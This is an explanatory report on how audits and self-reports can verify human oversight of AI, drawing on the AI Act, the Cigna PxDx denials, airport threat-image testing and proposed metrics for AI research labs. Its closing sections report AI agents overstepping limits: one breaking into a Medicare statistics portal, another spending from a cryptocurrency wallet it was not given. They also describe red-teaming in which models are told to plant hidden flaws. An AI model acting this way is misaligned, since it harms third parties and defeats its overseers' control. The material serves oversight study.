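# Verifying human oversight of AI in organisations: third-party audits and self-reports

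## Human oversight, self-reports and audits: what has to be shown

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. For example, a radiologist rereads a brain scan after software has marked a possible bleed, or a recruiter can reinstate an applicant whom a ranking tool has dropped. The overseer is the person whose job is to watch the system or review its outputs.

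Some human oversight happens outside the moment of decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, separates oversight into three layers. In its hospital examples, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a system designer watches for a slow loss of accuracy over many patients and eventually retrains the model, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses the term more narrowly. It calls operational measures before or during a system's use "control", and uses "oversight" mainly for governance and review after the fact. The European Union's AI Act includes both under "human oversight".

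Developers and deployers both make statements about human oversight. A developer (the AI Act says "provider") builds the AI system, and a deployer uses it in its own work. A hospital that buys scan-reading software is a deployer, and a bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both. The developer knows which warnings, explanations and stop functions it put into the product, while the deployer knows which staff used it, how many cases they had to clear that day and what they did with them.

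Patients, customers and regulators are outside both, and can learn about oversight mainly through self-reports and third-party audits. A self-report is any statement by an organisation about its own oversight, whether voluntary or required by law. A third-party audit is an examination by an outside body, against stated criteria and with a written conclusion. How useful the conclusion is depends on the criteria. If one auditor checks whether a qualified person signs off every decision, and another checks whether reviewers stop most of the wrong decisions, they could correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same office in the same week.

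### Assigned, carried out, effective

An organisation that says people supervise its AI may be making any of three claims. The first is that oversight is assigned, meaning the organisation has named the overseers, given them powers and written down a procedure. The second is that oversight is carried out, meaning those people regularly look at the outputs. The third is that oversight catches and corrects the system's errors.

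Auditors define a control as a specific procedure meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as a second reviewer's sign-off. Its design effectiveness is whether it would work if people followed it. Its operating effectiveness is whether, over a given period, people did follow it and it worked. Manheim and Homewood apply both ideas to AI. They write that overseeing an organisation includes making sure that its internal controls are suitably designed and working, and that the same applies to the AI systems it uses.

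The two vocabularies do not match one to one. An assessment of design only begins with assignment, since a procedure can name a competent reviewer and still have little chance of working, for instance because the reviewer's screen leaves out the data on which the system went wrong. Operating effectiveness has two parts. The first is carrying oversight out, for which logs and sign-offs can provide evidence. The second is catching and correcting errors, which normally takes a sound design as well as people who follow it.

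So evidence for one claim does not establish the next. An organisation chart and training certificates do not show that anyone reviewed a case. A log with a reviewer's approval against each of ten thousand outputs shows that somebody approved them, but not that the reviewer read them. A low number of corrections could mean that the system seldom errs or that the overseer seldom checks, and telling these apart takes a test in which the right answers are known. Corrected errors do not show that oversight works either, because the organisation may have learned of them from customer complaints rather than from its overseers.

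Review that looks diligent can miss errors mainly because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out that this bias is most likely with systems that work well. If the output is nearly always right, it is rational to attend to something else, and when nothing bad follows for a while, this becomes a habit that earlier researchers called "learned carelessness". A good accuracy record is therefore a reason to trust the overseers less, even as it justifies more trust in the system. Anchoring is a related effect, in which a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant before forming a view of the case becomes more likely to find the risk high, partly because the score draws attention to whatever agrees with it.

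Researchers disagree about how bad this is. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, argues that oversight as the AI Act envisages it risks remaining an illusion of control. Sterz and colleagues find the research mixed: people over-trust some systems and override others that were right, but in several studies they did catch the machine's mistakes. This evidence does not justify dismissing human oversight altogether. Whether oversight works depends on the particular arrangement, its staff and its workload, so the fact that an arrangement exists does not show that it works.

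"Works" also needs a definition, and Gaube and colleagues list three, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, a person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, people intervene when outputs are wrong and leave correct ones alone, well enough that human and machine together do better than either would alone. The difference matters in practice because an overseer who rejected every output would catch every error but would be useless, since they would also reject every correct output.

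### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is the best-known legal statement of what overseers should be able to do. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The purpose of oversight under the article is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseer must be "enabled" to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, show how easily such items turn into a checklist. The five items are set out below by the kind of evidence each would need.

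| Article 14(4): the overseer can … | A document can show | Only observation can show |
|---|---|---|
| (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | instructions that list known weaknesses; training records | whether overseers know where the system fails, and notice when it does |
| (b) remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on outputs | a briefing on automation bias; the order in which the screen presents case and output | whether overseers go on checking outputs that look plausible |
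| (c) interpret the output correctly | explanation tools and guides | whether overseers take a score to mean what it means |
| (d) disregard, override or reverse an output | written authority; an override function; a log of its use | whether overseers override the wrong outputs, and whether the override sticks |
| (e) intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | a technical specification; the record of a stop drill | whether the stop works in time, and whether anyone would use it |

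Documents come closest to settling whether an overseer can stop the system, but even then someone has to press the stop button to check that it works. Sterz and colleagues give a broken stop button as an example of a "pseudo-option", a power that an overseer only seems to have.

A certificate shows that a person attended a course, but not that they understand the system or can interpret its output. To test that, an auditor has to question them about specific cases. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list requires overseers to interpret the system's output but does not mention its input. An overseer who cannot tell that the system received the wrong data will often be unable to tell that its answer is wrong.

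Automation bias is the strangest item. The text calls for awareness of it, which the checklist of Langer and colleagues turns into an entry that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs". A half-hour slide presentation would satisfy that entry without showing that the overseer can resist the bias. Sterz and colleagues add that the item looks out of place, since exhaustion, low motivation and several other biases do similar damage and are not mentioned. The design of the screen might be better documentary evidence. If overseers must record their own judgement before the AI's output appears, the output cannot anchor that judgement, and an outsider can confirm the order from the specification.

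An organisation could truthfully state that all its overseers have the power to overrule an AI system even if the organisation's procedures discourage them from using it. Sterz and colleagues describe overseers who must file a report after every override and who let an output stand because they expect to have no good explanation for overriding it.

Read literally, the word "enabled" in paragraph 4 concerns design, meaning what overseers are in a position to do. Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, and to support them. An organisation with all five items in order has a good deal of evidence about assignment and some about design. That may not satisfy the law, because Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which Sterz and colleagues read as a separate threshold. Nobody has yet defined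 that threshold, and in a dispute a court would have to decide whether a particular arrangement met it. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete, testable standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially where auditors accept justifications written after the fact.

Paragraph 5 also bars deployers of certain systems that identify people from acting on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A document can show that two people signed, but it is less certain that two people catch more errors than one. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers, they found a risk that neither overseer would take responsibility.

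### What an overseer needs in order to succeed

Sterz and colleagues describe the legal list as a loose collection. They propose a more systematic account, in which an overseer is effective at catching errors if and only if four conditions hold.

- Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking. An overseer whose objections nobody acts on has no such power.
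- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which remedies exist and what each would do. It need not be perfect knowledge.
- Self-control means being able to choose an action and follow through with it, which includes staying attentive. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails however good the controls are.
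- Fitting intentions are a real wish to reduce the risk. A personnel manager who must both guard against unfair rankings and invite only the strongest candidates has a reason to leave an unfair ranking alone.

The first three conditions are roughly what philosophers require for moral responsibility, so the definition shortens to responsibility plus fitting intentions. A person who has the title of overseer, but neither the information nor the power to prevent a harm, is therefore not responsible for it. Gaube and colleagues warn that such people become scapegoats for failures by designers or the organisation.

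Their own framework breaks oversight into steps, and an auditor may find it easier to use. To monitor a system, overseers must have the right information, be able to detect the relevant cues in it, and interpret those cues correctly. To intervene, they must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention must be available and viable in the circumstances. If any one of these conditions fails, an error can get through. A radiologist may have the scan, notice the shadow, interpret it correctly and have the authority to change the report, but still leave the software's version unchanged because forty more scans are waiting.

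Much of this can be inspected without an experiment. An outsider can look at system permissions, what the review screen displays, caseloads and targets. Intentions are harder to inspect, though pay and performance targets are a fair proxy, and Gaube and colleagues single out targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. Such inspection is most useful for finding faults. One missing condition is good reason to doubt that overseers catch errors, but even when all the conditions appear to be met, inspection does not measure how many errors overseers catch. Both frameworks are also conceptual. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because it depends on the setting, and they say that linking workplace factors to particular conditions needs considerable empirical research. An auditor who adopts either framework has to set the thresholds.

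### Cigna's physicians and the automated denials

At the American health insurer Cigna, qualified people were in place exactly where oversight should happen. In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna handled this for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments. Its software system, PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares each claim with a list of procedures that the company accepts for given illnesses and marks mismatches for denial. Cigna's medical directors, who are physicians on its staff, then signed the denials in batches and, according to former employees, did not see any patient records.

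Physicians made over 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal company documents. That is about 100 hours of physicians' time in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. A former Cigna doctor said that a batch of fifty took ten seconds. Every month the medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

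Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a later press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments to physicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. The company stressed that review takes place after treatment, so that no patient goes without care because of it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes a company statement that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". By Cigna's description, the software matches codes, which is far from machine learning. The case is still relevant here because a machine proposed an outcome and a person had to approve it, as in most human review of AI, and matching codes is if anything easier to check than a model's prediction.

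Patients sued Cigna, relying on its policies, which stated that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna answered that it had kept this promise because doctors did use the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge wrote that an algorithm cannot make the decision under the policies' own wording, even if a medical director "pushes the button".

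The court was ruling on whether the case could go forward, so it took the patients' allegations as true. It allowed the claim that Cigna had breached its duties as administrator of the plans, and dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. It also found that three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. Cigna sends a distinctive letter with each PxDx denial, but no such letters existed for those three, and they had no evidence to the contrary. No court has yet decided what the medical directors did. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that lawyers for both sides were still arranging depositions in August 2026, after Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Trial is set for 30 November 2027.

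The reported facts support the claim that oversight was assigned. The policies named the role, physicians filled it, and the denial letter in ProPublica's main example had a medical director's signature.

Whether oversight was carried out depends on how the control is defined. If the control is that a medical director signs each denial, it seems to have operated almost perfectly, and an auditor who checked a sample of denials for signatures would have reported no exceptions. But the policies promised a physician's decision about medical necessity, and if that is the control, 1.2 seconds and an unopened file are strong evidence that it did not operate. The auditor could have found this by comparing timestamps. The design was also at fault. Even a conscientious medical director who followed the PxDx procedure exactly would have had no patient record to check the software against, so epistemic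 access was missing from the start, and the scorecards gave nobody a reason to seek it.

The reporting contains no support for the claim that oversight caught and corrected errors, though it gives no error rate either. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer reversed it seven months after the test. One case is weak evidence about 300,000 denials, and many of the others may have been correct under the plans. But Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so most wrong denials would never have been discovered. In a letter that ProPublica reported, a congressional committee chair cited a reversal figure of about 80 percent for a different kind of denial, where insurers refuse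 requests for approval before treatment, and asked in effect whether PxDx was any better. Answering her would require independent physicians to review a random sample of PxDx denials together with the patient files.

There is some evidence that reviewers can catch errors when they have access to the case files. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a former medical director who reviewed cases prepared by Cigna's nurses. She found wrong names, body parts and diseases. In the file of a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, the nurse had entered the mother as the patient, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. Day says her bosses put her on a performance plan because of her pace and told her to work faster.

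## How to test whether overseers catch errors

To judge whether overseers catch errors, a tester needs to know which outputs were wrong and what the overseers did with them. Testing methods differ mainly in how much of this the tester knows. Someone working through a checklist knows none of it, while a researcher running a controlled study knows the right answer to every case. The organisation itself or an outsider with enough access can use any of these methods. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

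| Method | What the tester does | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | confirms that roles, training and functions exist | whether anyone uses them |
| Interview | questions overseers about the system and about past cases | whether they apply what they know when busy |
| Log review | examines who opened which case, for how long, and what they decided | whether the decisions were right |
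| Override rate | counts how often overseers changed an output | whether they changed the wrong ones |
| Defect retrospective | traces known errors back to the review that let them through | errors that nobody has found yet |
| Seeded errors | places known mistakes among real cases | mistakes unlike the seeded ones |
| Controlled study | gives overseers cases with known answers under set conditions | whether they do as well in ordinary work |

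### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer and colleagues place checklists at one end of a continuum and empirical tests at the other. A checklist based on Article 14 is quick to work through and resembles how auditors already check other products. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice faulty outputs, step in when they should and override correctly.

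The writer of a checklist could go on indefinitely adding ever more detailed items about the overseers' skills or the longest shift they may work, without learning whether they catch errors. No one has settled how often to repeat the assessment, or whether signs of failure should trigger a new one.

*Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trained and tested the people who screen passengers and bags at American airports. At nine of the ten airports that GAO contacted, screeners learned of some changes in procedure from "read and sign" binders, where they signed to confirm that they had read each change. Screeners reported that this did not ensure they understood how to apply the changes, so an auditor with a checklist would have found the signatures in order even if screeners had not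 understood what they signed. About 640 times a year, the TSA also sent evaluators with checklists to observe covertly whether screeners followed procedure and dealt properly with passengers. Scores generally stayed above 80 percent, but GAO notes that these visits did not directly measure whether screeners detected threats.

Empirical tests measure much more directly whether overseers catch errors, but they cost far more. They need people trained in psychology or in research on how humans use computers, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. Results from one workplace may not apply to another. Someone supervising a self-driving vehicle has to stay alert for long periods, while someone reviewing loan decisions may need training in ethical reasoning. A software update or a change of staff can also make a result out of date. For some risks, there is no agreed right answer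 to score overseers against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so the tester has to choose one first.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as it would have at Cigna. The harm that a missed error could do is a better reason to pay for a test than an unclear checklist result.

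### Interviews and logs

An interview can show whether overseers know what they need to know. The most useful questions are about cases the overseer has already decided, such as why they accepted a particular score and what would have made them reject it. An overseer who cannot answer probably did not check the case seriously. A good answer is weaker evidence, because the overseer has had time to think and may not reason that way when busy.

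Logs record what overseers do, so they do not depend on self-reports. Very short review times, like those at Cigna, can show that nobody read the files, but an average of five minutes would not show that reviewers had read them, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for companies that use AI in their own research and development (R&D). One is the time researchers spend reviewing AI outputs, which software would measure by classifying the activity on their screens. Chan and colleagues warn that time is an imperfect guide to quality and doesn't capture mental effort. Another metric is a list of the actions that AI systems may take with and without human approval. As with any policy document, staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without thinking.

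### Why override rates mislead

An organisation can use its existing logs to calculate its override rate, the share of outputs that overseers change or reject. It can learn little about overseers' vigilance from this rate unless it also knows what share of outputs were wrong.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 5 percent of them are wrong, and overseers change 1 percent. That makes 500 errors and 100 changes. Even if every change corrected an error, overseers fixed only a fifth of the errors, and 400 got through. The share they fixed could be much lower, because some of the changes may have replaced correct outputs.

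| The 100 changes | Errors corrected | Share of the 500 errors | Correct outputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All were right | 100 | 20% | 0 |
| Half were right | 50 | 10% | 50 |
| Overseers picked outputs at random | about 5 | about 1% | about 95 |

All three groups of overseers would report the same override rate. In general, the share of errors that overseers correct cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate.

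A higher override rate is not necessarily better. If 0.5 percent of 10,000 outputs were wrong, overseers who made 100 changes might have caught all 50 errors, but they would also have changed at least 50 correct outputs. If a manager set a target for overrides, the rate would be even less useful, because overseers could meet the target with trivial changes.

The missing error rate has to come from a source other than the overseers, such as independent experts who carefully re-examine a random sample of outputs, including those that overseers approved. With that estimate, an outsider can calculate the ceiling and may be able to show that oversight is failing. To show that oversight is working, the outsider also has to know which outputs the overseers changed.

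### Tracing defects back to the review

Errors found later can show what a review missed. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a company randomly samples AI-generated outputs, such as code changes or analyses of experiments. For each output, staff record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped with the review. They also record any defects, how serious these were, and whether someone found them during review, after review or only once the output was in use. The company then reports how many outputs had defects and how long it took to find them.

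This links errors to particular kinds of review, which an override rate cannot do, but it still covers only the errors that someone found. If reviewers caught 40 defects and users later reported 10, the reviewers seem to have caught 80 percent, but each missed defect found later lowers that figure. Comparing kinds of review can also mislead, because a company will probably review its riskiest outputs most thoroughly, and those outputs may have more defects to begin with.

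Chan and colleagues rate this as the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. Defects in computer code are fairly clear, but experts may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, sometimes for years. People and AI systems produce many outputs together, so the company has to track which parts came from each. Two companies may also define review differently, one counting a quick glance and the other only a detailed check.

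### Seeded errors in airport screening

Testers can plant errors and record whether overseers catch them, instead of waiting for real mistakes to surface. Airports have used this method for years under the name threat image projection, as real bombs are too rare to show how well a screener performs. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or a bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and gives the screener immediate feedback. Managers at US airports must check the results every month and provide more training to screeners who fall below a target. EU rules set a minimum, and screeners who miss it must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

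A high score may still overstate how well screeners would do against real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners detected 88 percent of the projected images. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. After correction for sampling, 34 percent looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay in implausible places, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those with the threat inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the score probably overestimates detection of real threats, though it remains useful for comparing screeners with one another. Similarly, an audit that seeds crude errors into AI outputs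 is likely to overestimate how well overseers catch real ones.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and earlier studies found this in students, trained radiologists and airport screeners. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display out of ten. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with eye tracking and two targets, the share of targets that students found rose from 68 to about 76 percent.

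In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and for some of them every extra display contained the same letter. These students became better at finding that letter but not the other. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the extra displays drawing the students' attention towards shapes like that letter.

The improvement is real for an organisation that seeds errors all year, at least for errors that resemble the seeded ones. But if an auditor seeds errors for only a week, overseers probably catch a larger share of errors that week than during the rest of the year. An auditor who seeds reports attached to the wrong patient would also learn little about whether radiologists notice a misread scan. Whoever runs the test must withdraw any seeded error that the overseers miss before it affects a patient or an applicant.

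Even good seeded errors are of little use if the results aren't collected. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14 percent of US airports sent the TSA no threat image results. Software problems had kept the function off for a long time on some new X-ray machines, and some older machines could not upload results automatically. The TSA had no process for checking which airports had reported. GAO records that the agency issued new procedures in October 2016 and began to follow up on missing data. The TSA later analysed several months of results and concluded that the images kept screeners vigilant but did not help it design training.

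Results can also depend on who runs the test. In a separate programme, local TSA staff arranged for people to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than when local staff ran them, though the exact results are classified. TSA officials suspected that some of the local tests had not stayed secret. Several airports had trouble finding people whom the screeners would not recognise, and one used new recruits and National Guard members. The gap narrowed after the TSA showed local managers the contractor's findings and extended the contractor's work by six months. An organisation could likewise publish a misleading seeded-error score in good faith if its overseers had learned to spot the tests.

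### How many cases a test needs

A small random sample can reveal a common failure but not a rare one. Let f be the share of cases that are failures, and C the chance of finding at least one. Each randomly chosen case is sound with probability 1 − f, so the chance that n cases are all sound is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − f)

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives such figures at 50, 90 and 99 percent, for planning audits of AI companies' research. The table adds 95 percent, and all figures are rounded up to whole cases.

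| Failure rate f | C = 50% | C = 90% | C = 95% | C = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |

If a quarter of the cases are failures, 17 random checks will almost certainly find one. If only 0.1 percent are failures, it takes 2,995 checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. When failures are rare, Bodkin and colleagues advise auditors to look for warning signs as well as sampling at random.

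The formula assumes that the tester picks cases at random, that failures are independent of one another, and that the tester recognises a failure when they see one. Independence is the easiest assumption to break. If most missed errors come from one tired reviewer or one faulty software update, they cluster, and a tester who draws all 59 cases from two shifts learns little about the others. The formula also gives only the chance of finding at least one failure, so finding one in 59 cases does not mean that the failure rate is 5 percent.

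Overseers who catch every seeded error in a test may still miss errors in practice. Suppose an auditor seeds 60 errors and the overseers catch them all. If they usually missed 5 percent of such errors, they would have only about a 4.6 percent chance of catching all 60 (0.95⁶⁰). The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 5 percent. If the overseers miss one of the 60, that upper limit rises to nearly 8 percent. Both limits apply only to errors like the seeded ones, under the conditions of the test.

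Auditors need far fewer cases if they plant known errors than if they check real outputs. Suppose 5 percent of outputs are wrong and overseers miss a fifth of those, so 1 percent of all outputs contain a missed error. An auditor who re-examines outputs at random needs 299 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missed error. If overseers also miss a fifth of planted errors, the auditor needs to plant only 14 for the same chance of seeing one missed.

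### Controlled studies

In a controlled study, researchers know the right answer to every case, so they can count both the errors that overseers miss and the correct outputs that overseers wrongly change. They can also vary one condition at a time. For example, half of the overseers might see the AI's answer immediately, while the other half have to record their own judgement first. If the researchers assign overseers to these groups at random, a clear difference in results is good evidence that the order matters.

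Chan and colleagues suggest comparing teams of people and AI with people alone and AI alone. If the people in the mixed teams mainly check the AI's work, and the teams do better than the AI alone, the checking improves the results. The comparison doesn't measure oversight if the people and the AI work on different parts of the task.

Skilled participants in controlled studies are expensive, and differences between them make it hard to compare results from one year to the next. They also know they are being studied. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A controlled study is the best way to choose between designs, but its participants may catch more errors than overseers do in ordinary work. Seeding errors in the live system gives a better estimate of the ordinary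 catch rate.

### Metrics for AI companies' own research

Oversight is especially strained at the companies that build the most advanced AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75 percent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Chan and colleagues designed their metrics for this setting, to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Besides permission lists, retrospectives and reviewing time, they propose asking staff how far AI shaped high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, and what oversight people exercised. Staff may play down the AI's part to protect their reputations. Companies would also count incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the research, though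 they would miss systems that hide their actions well.

Another of their metrics works much like seeded errors. In "oversight red-teaming", a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws in a sealed-off copy of its research environment, and measures how many attempts its safeguards catch. This tests whether the safeguards could catch sabotage, but it doesn't measure how often an AI would attempt it unprompted. Bodkin and colleagues add that the proposal emphasises automated safeguards more than whether the people involved understand what is happening.

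Their main objection is that such metrics lag behind events and come without thresholds. Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics lag, so there may be much less time to act once a trend looks worrying. Lag is less of a problem for permission lists and red-teaming, which concern a company's current safeguards. The lack of thresholds is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues recommend reading metrics together, and say it would be a serious concern if defects and AI involvement in major decisions both rose, but they do not say how large a rise should stop the work. They also acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify figures that companies collect about themselves.

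Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. By the later period, the median regular contributor was submitting 183 percent more code. Where the researchers detected no AI use, the share of code changes reviewed by someone other than the author stayed close to 80 percent. Where they detected AI use, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when they gave more weight to repositories with more regular contributors.

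Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell much further. By June 2026 they were at 46 percent of the early 2024 level on changes with no detected AI use, and 36 percent on changes with detected AI use. Anyone who counted only how many changes were reviewed would have missed this drop.

Part of the fall comes from larger code changes. Where no AI use was detected, monthly totals give an average of about 1.4 comments per reviewed change in January 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, while the average reviewed change grew from about 350 lines to 600. Reviewers were probably checking each line less closely, but AI tools may also have removed some of the mistakes that people used to comment on.

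The sharpest drop was among 42 accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, apparently with automation tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20 percent in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, the June figure was 44 percent, so newer projects account for much of the drop. The study did not measure errors, and nobody knows how many comments are enough.

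### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, in which outside experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to test whether they understand it. The audit has a pass mark and four main steps.

1. **Selection.** Auditors who work inside the company for months follow its projects and choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns. They may choose it for its importance, because of warning signs such as thin review, or at random. They study the code and records before they tell the team.
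2. **Meeting.** The team gets too little notice to cram. For about ninety minutes its members explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Nobody has to know everything, as long as somebody can explain each important part.
3. **Grade.** The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team needs a deep understanding of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the results. It does not have to explain why the AI model behaves as it does, beyond what the field already knows. One critical gap is enough for a failure.
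4. **Consequences.** After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team shows that it has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and the company withdraws the affected releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in place meanwhile. The company may not punish individuals for a poor result.

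An invented case in the paper shows why the auditors ask follow-up questions. A team builds a program that runs many experiments and automatically promotes the model with the best score. The team's leader describes the design well and says that runs that stop early are dropped from the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where that happens, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could have won, and nobody present knows whether one has. The team fails the audit, even though colleagues had reviewed every change and all the usual metrics looked normal.

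Overseers need more than an understanding of the work to catch errors. In a second invented case, an engineer makes a flawed argument for ignoring an odd test result, and the team still passes because the engineer understands the work and can discuss the flaw. Bodkin and colleagues intend this because they want the grade to measure understanding, not the quality of the research. A company could therefore pass every audit and still release mistakes that its staff could have understood but did not notice.

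The method is also untried. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure if the true rate is 10 percent. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of staff time, not counting the work of setting up access. They also want separate auditors to agree on at least 90 percent of their ratings. If the pilot found no gaps, either the researchers understood their work or the audits could not detect a lack of understanding, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the pilot could not show which. Seeding might help here too. The company could send a few teams to explain work they had only read about the day before, and see whether the auditors noticed.

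## What organisations report about their own oversight

Self-reports usually contain a policy, the name of a committee or an account of one incident, so readers have to infer how well people supervise the AI. An organisation could give more direct evidence by testing its overseers with seeded errors and publishing the share they caught.

### Kinds of self-report

| Kind | What the organisation states | What a reader can learn about oversight | What stays open |
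|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | what it will do before it builds, releases or uses a risky system | who is supposed to decide, and on what grounds | whether anyone follows it |
| Transparency report | what it has done, sometimes with statistics | which reviews took place | whether the reviews caught errors |
| Questionnaire | answers to an outsider's questions | how its arrangements compare with those of others | whatever nobody asked; why some did not reply |
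| Signed management statement | that a named executive vouches for a fact or a control | who is answerable if it is false | how the executive checked |
| Incident disclosure | what went wrong in one case | who noticed, how soon, and what they did | failures that nobody found or chose to publish |

Frameworks and management statements mostly support the claim that an organisation has assigned responsibility for oversight. A transparency report can also support the claim that people carry it out, for instance if it gives the number of releases a review board examined and sent back. A detailed incident disclosure comes closest to evidence on whether oversight works, because it shows whether the organisation's own people caught the failure and how long they took, but a handful of incidents can't establish what share of failures they catch.

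### Why an organisation's own account is worth having

Insiders know things outsiders could not find out alone. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the breach through emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of it from OpenAI, which had found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", records that no Australian official could have searched.

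Insiders can also see how a failure came about. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a test on 26 June in which an OpenAI model came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to pay for something. OpenAI had a log of the model's written reasoning, which someone tracing the payment from outside would not have seen. The log included doubts about whether the payment was allowed, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

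Self-reports take little enough work that organisations can publish them often. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave companies four weeks, or up to six on request, to report on 100 items. The whole exercise, including designing the items and checking and scoring the answers, took a year. By comparison, OpenAI's public list of misbehaving agents grew from six cases in mid-September 2026 to 19 a month later.

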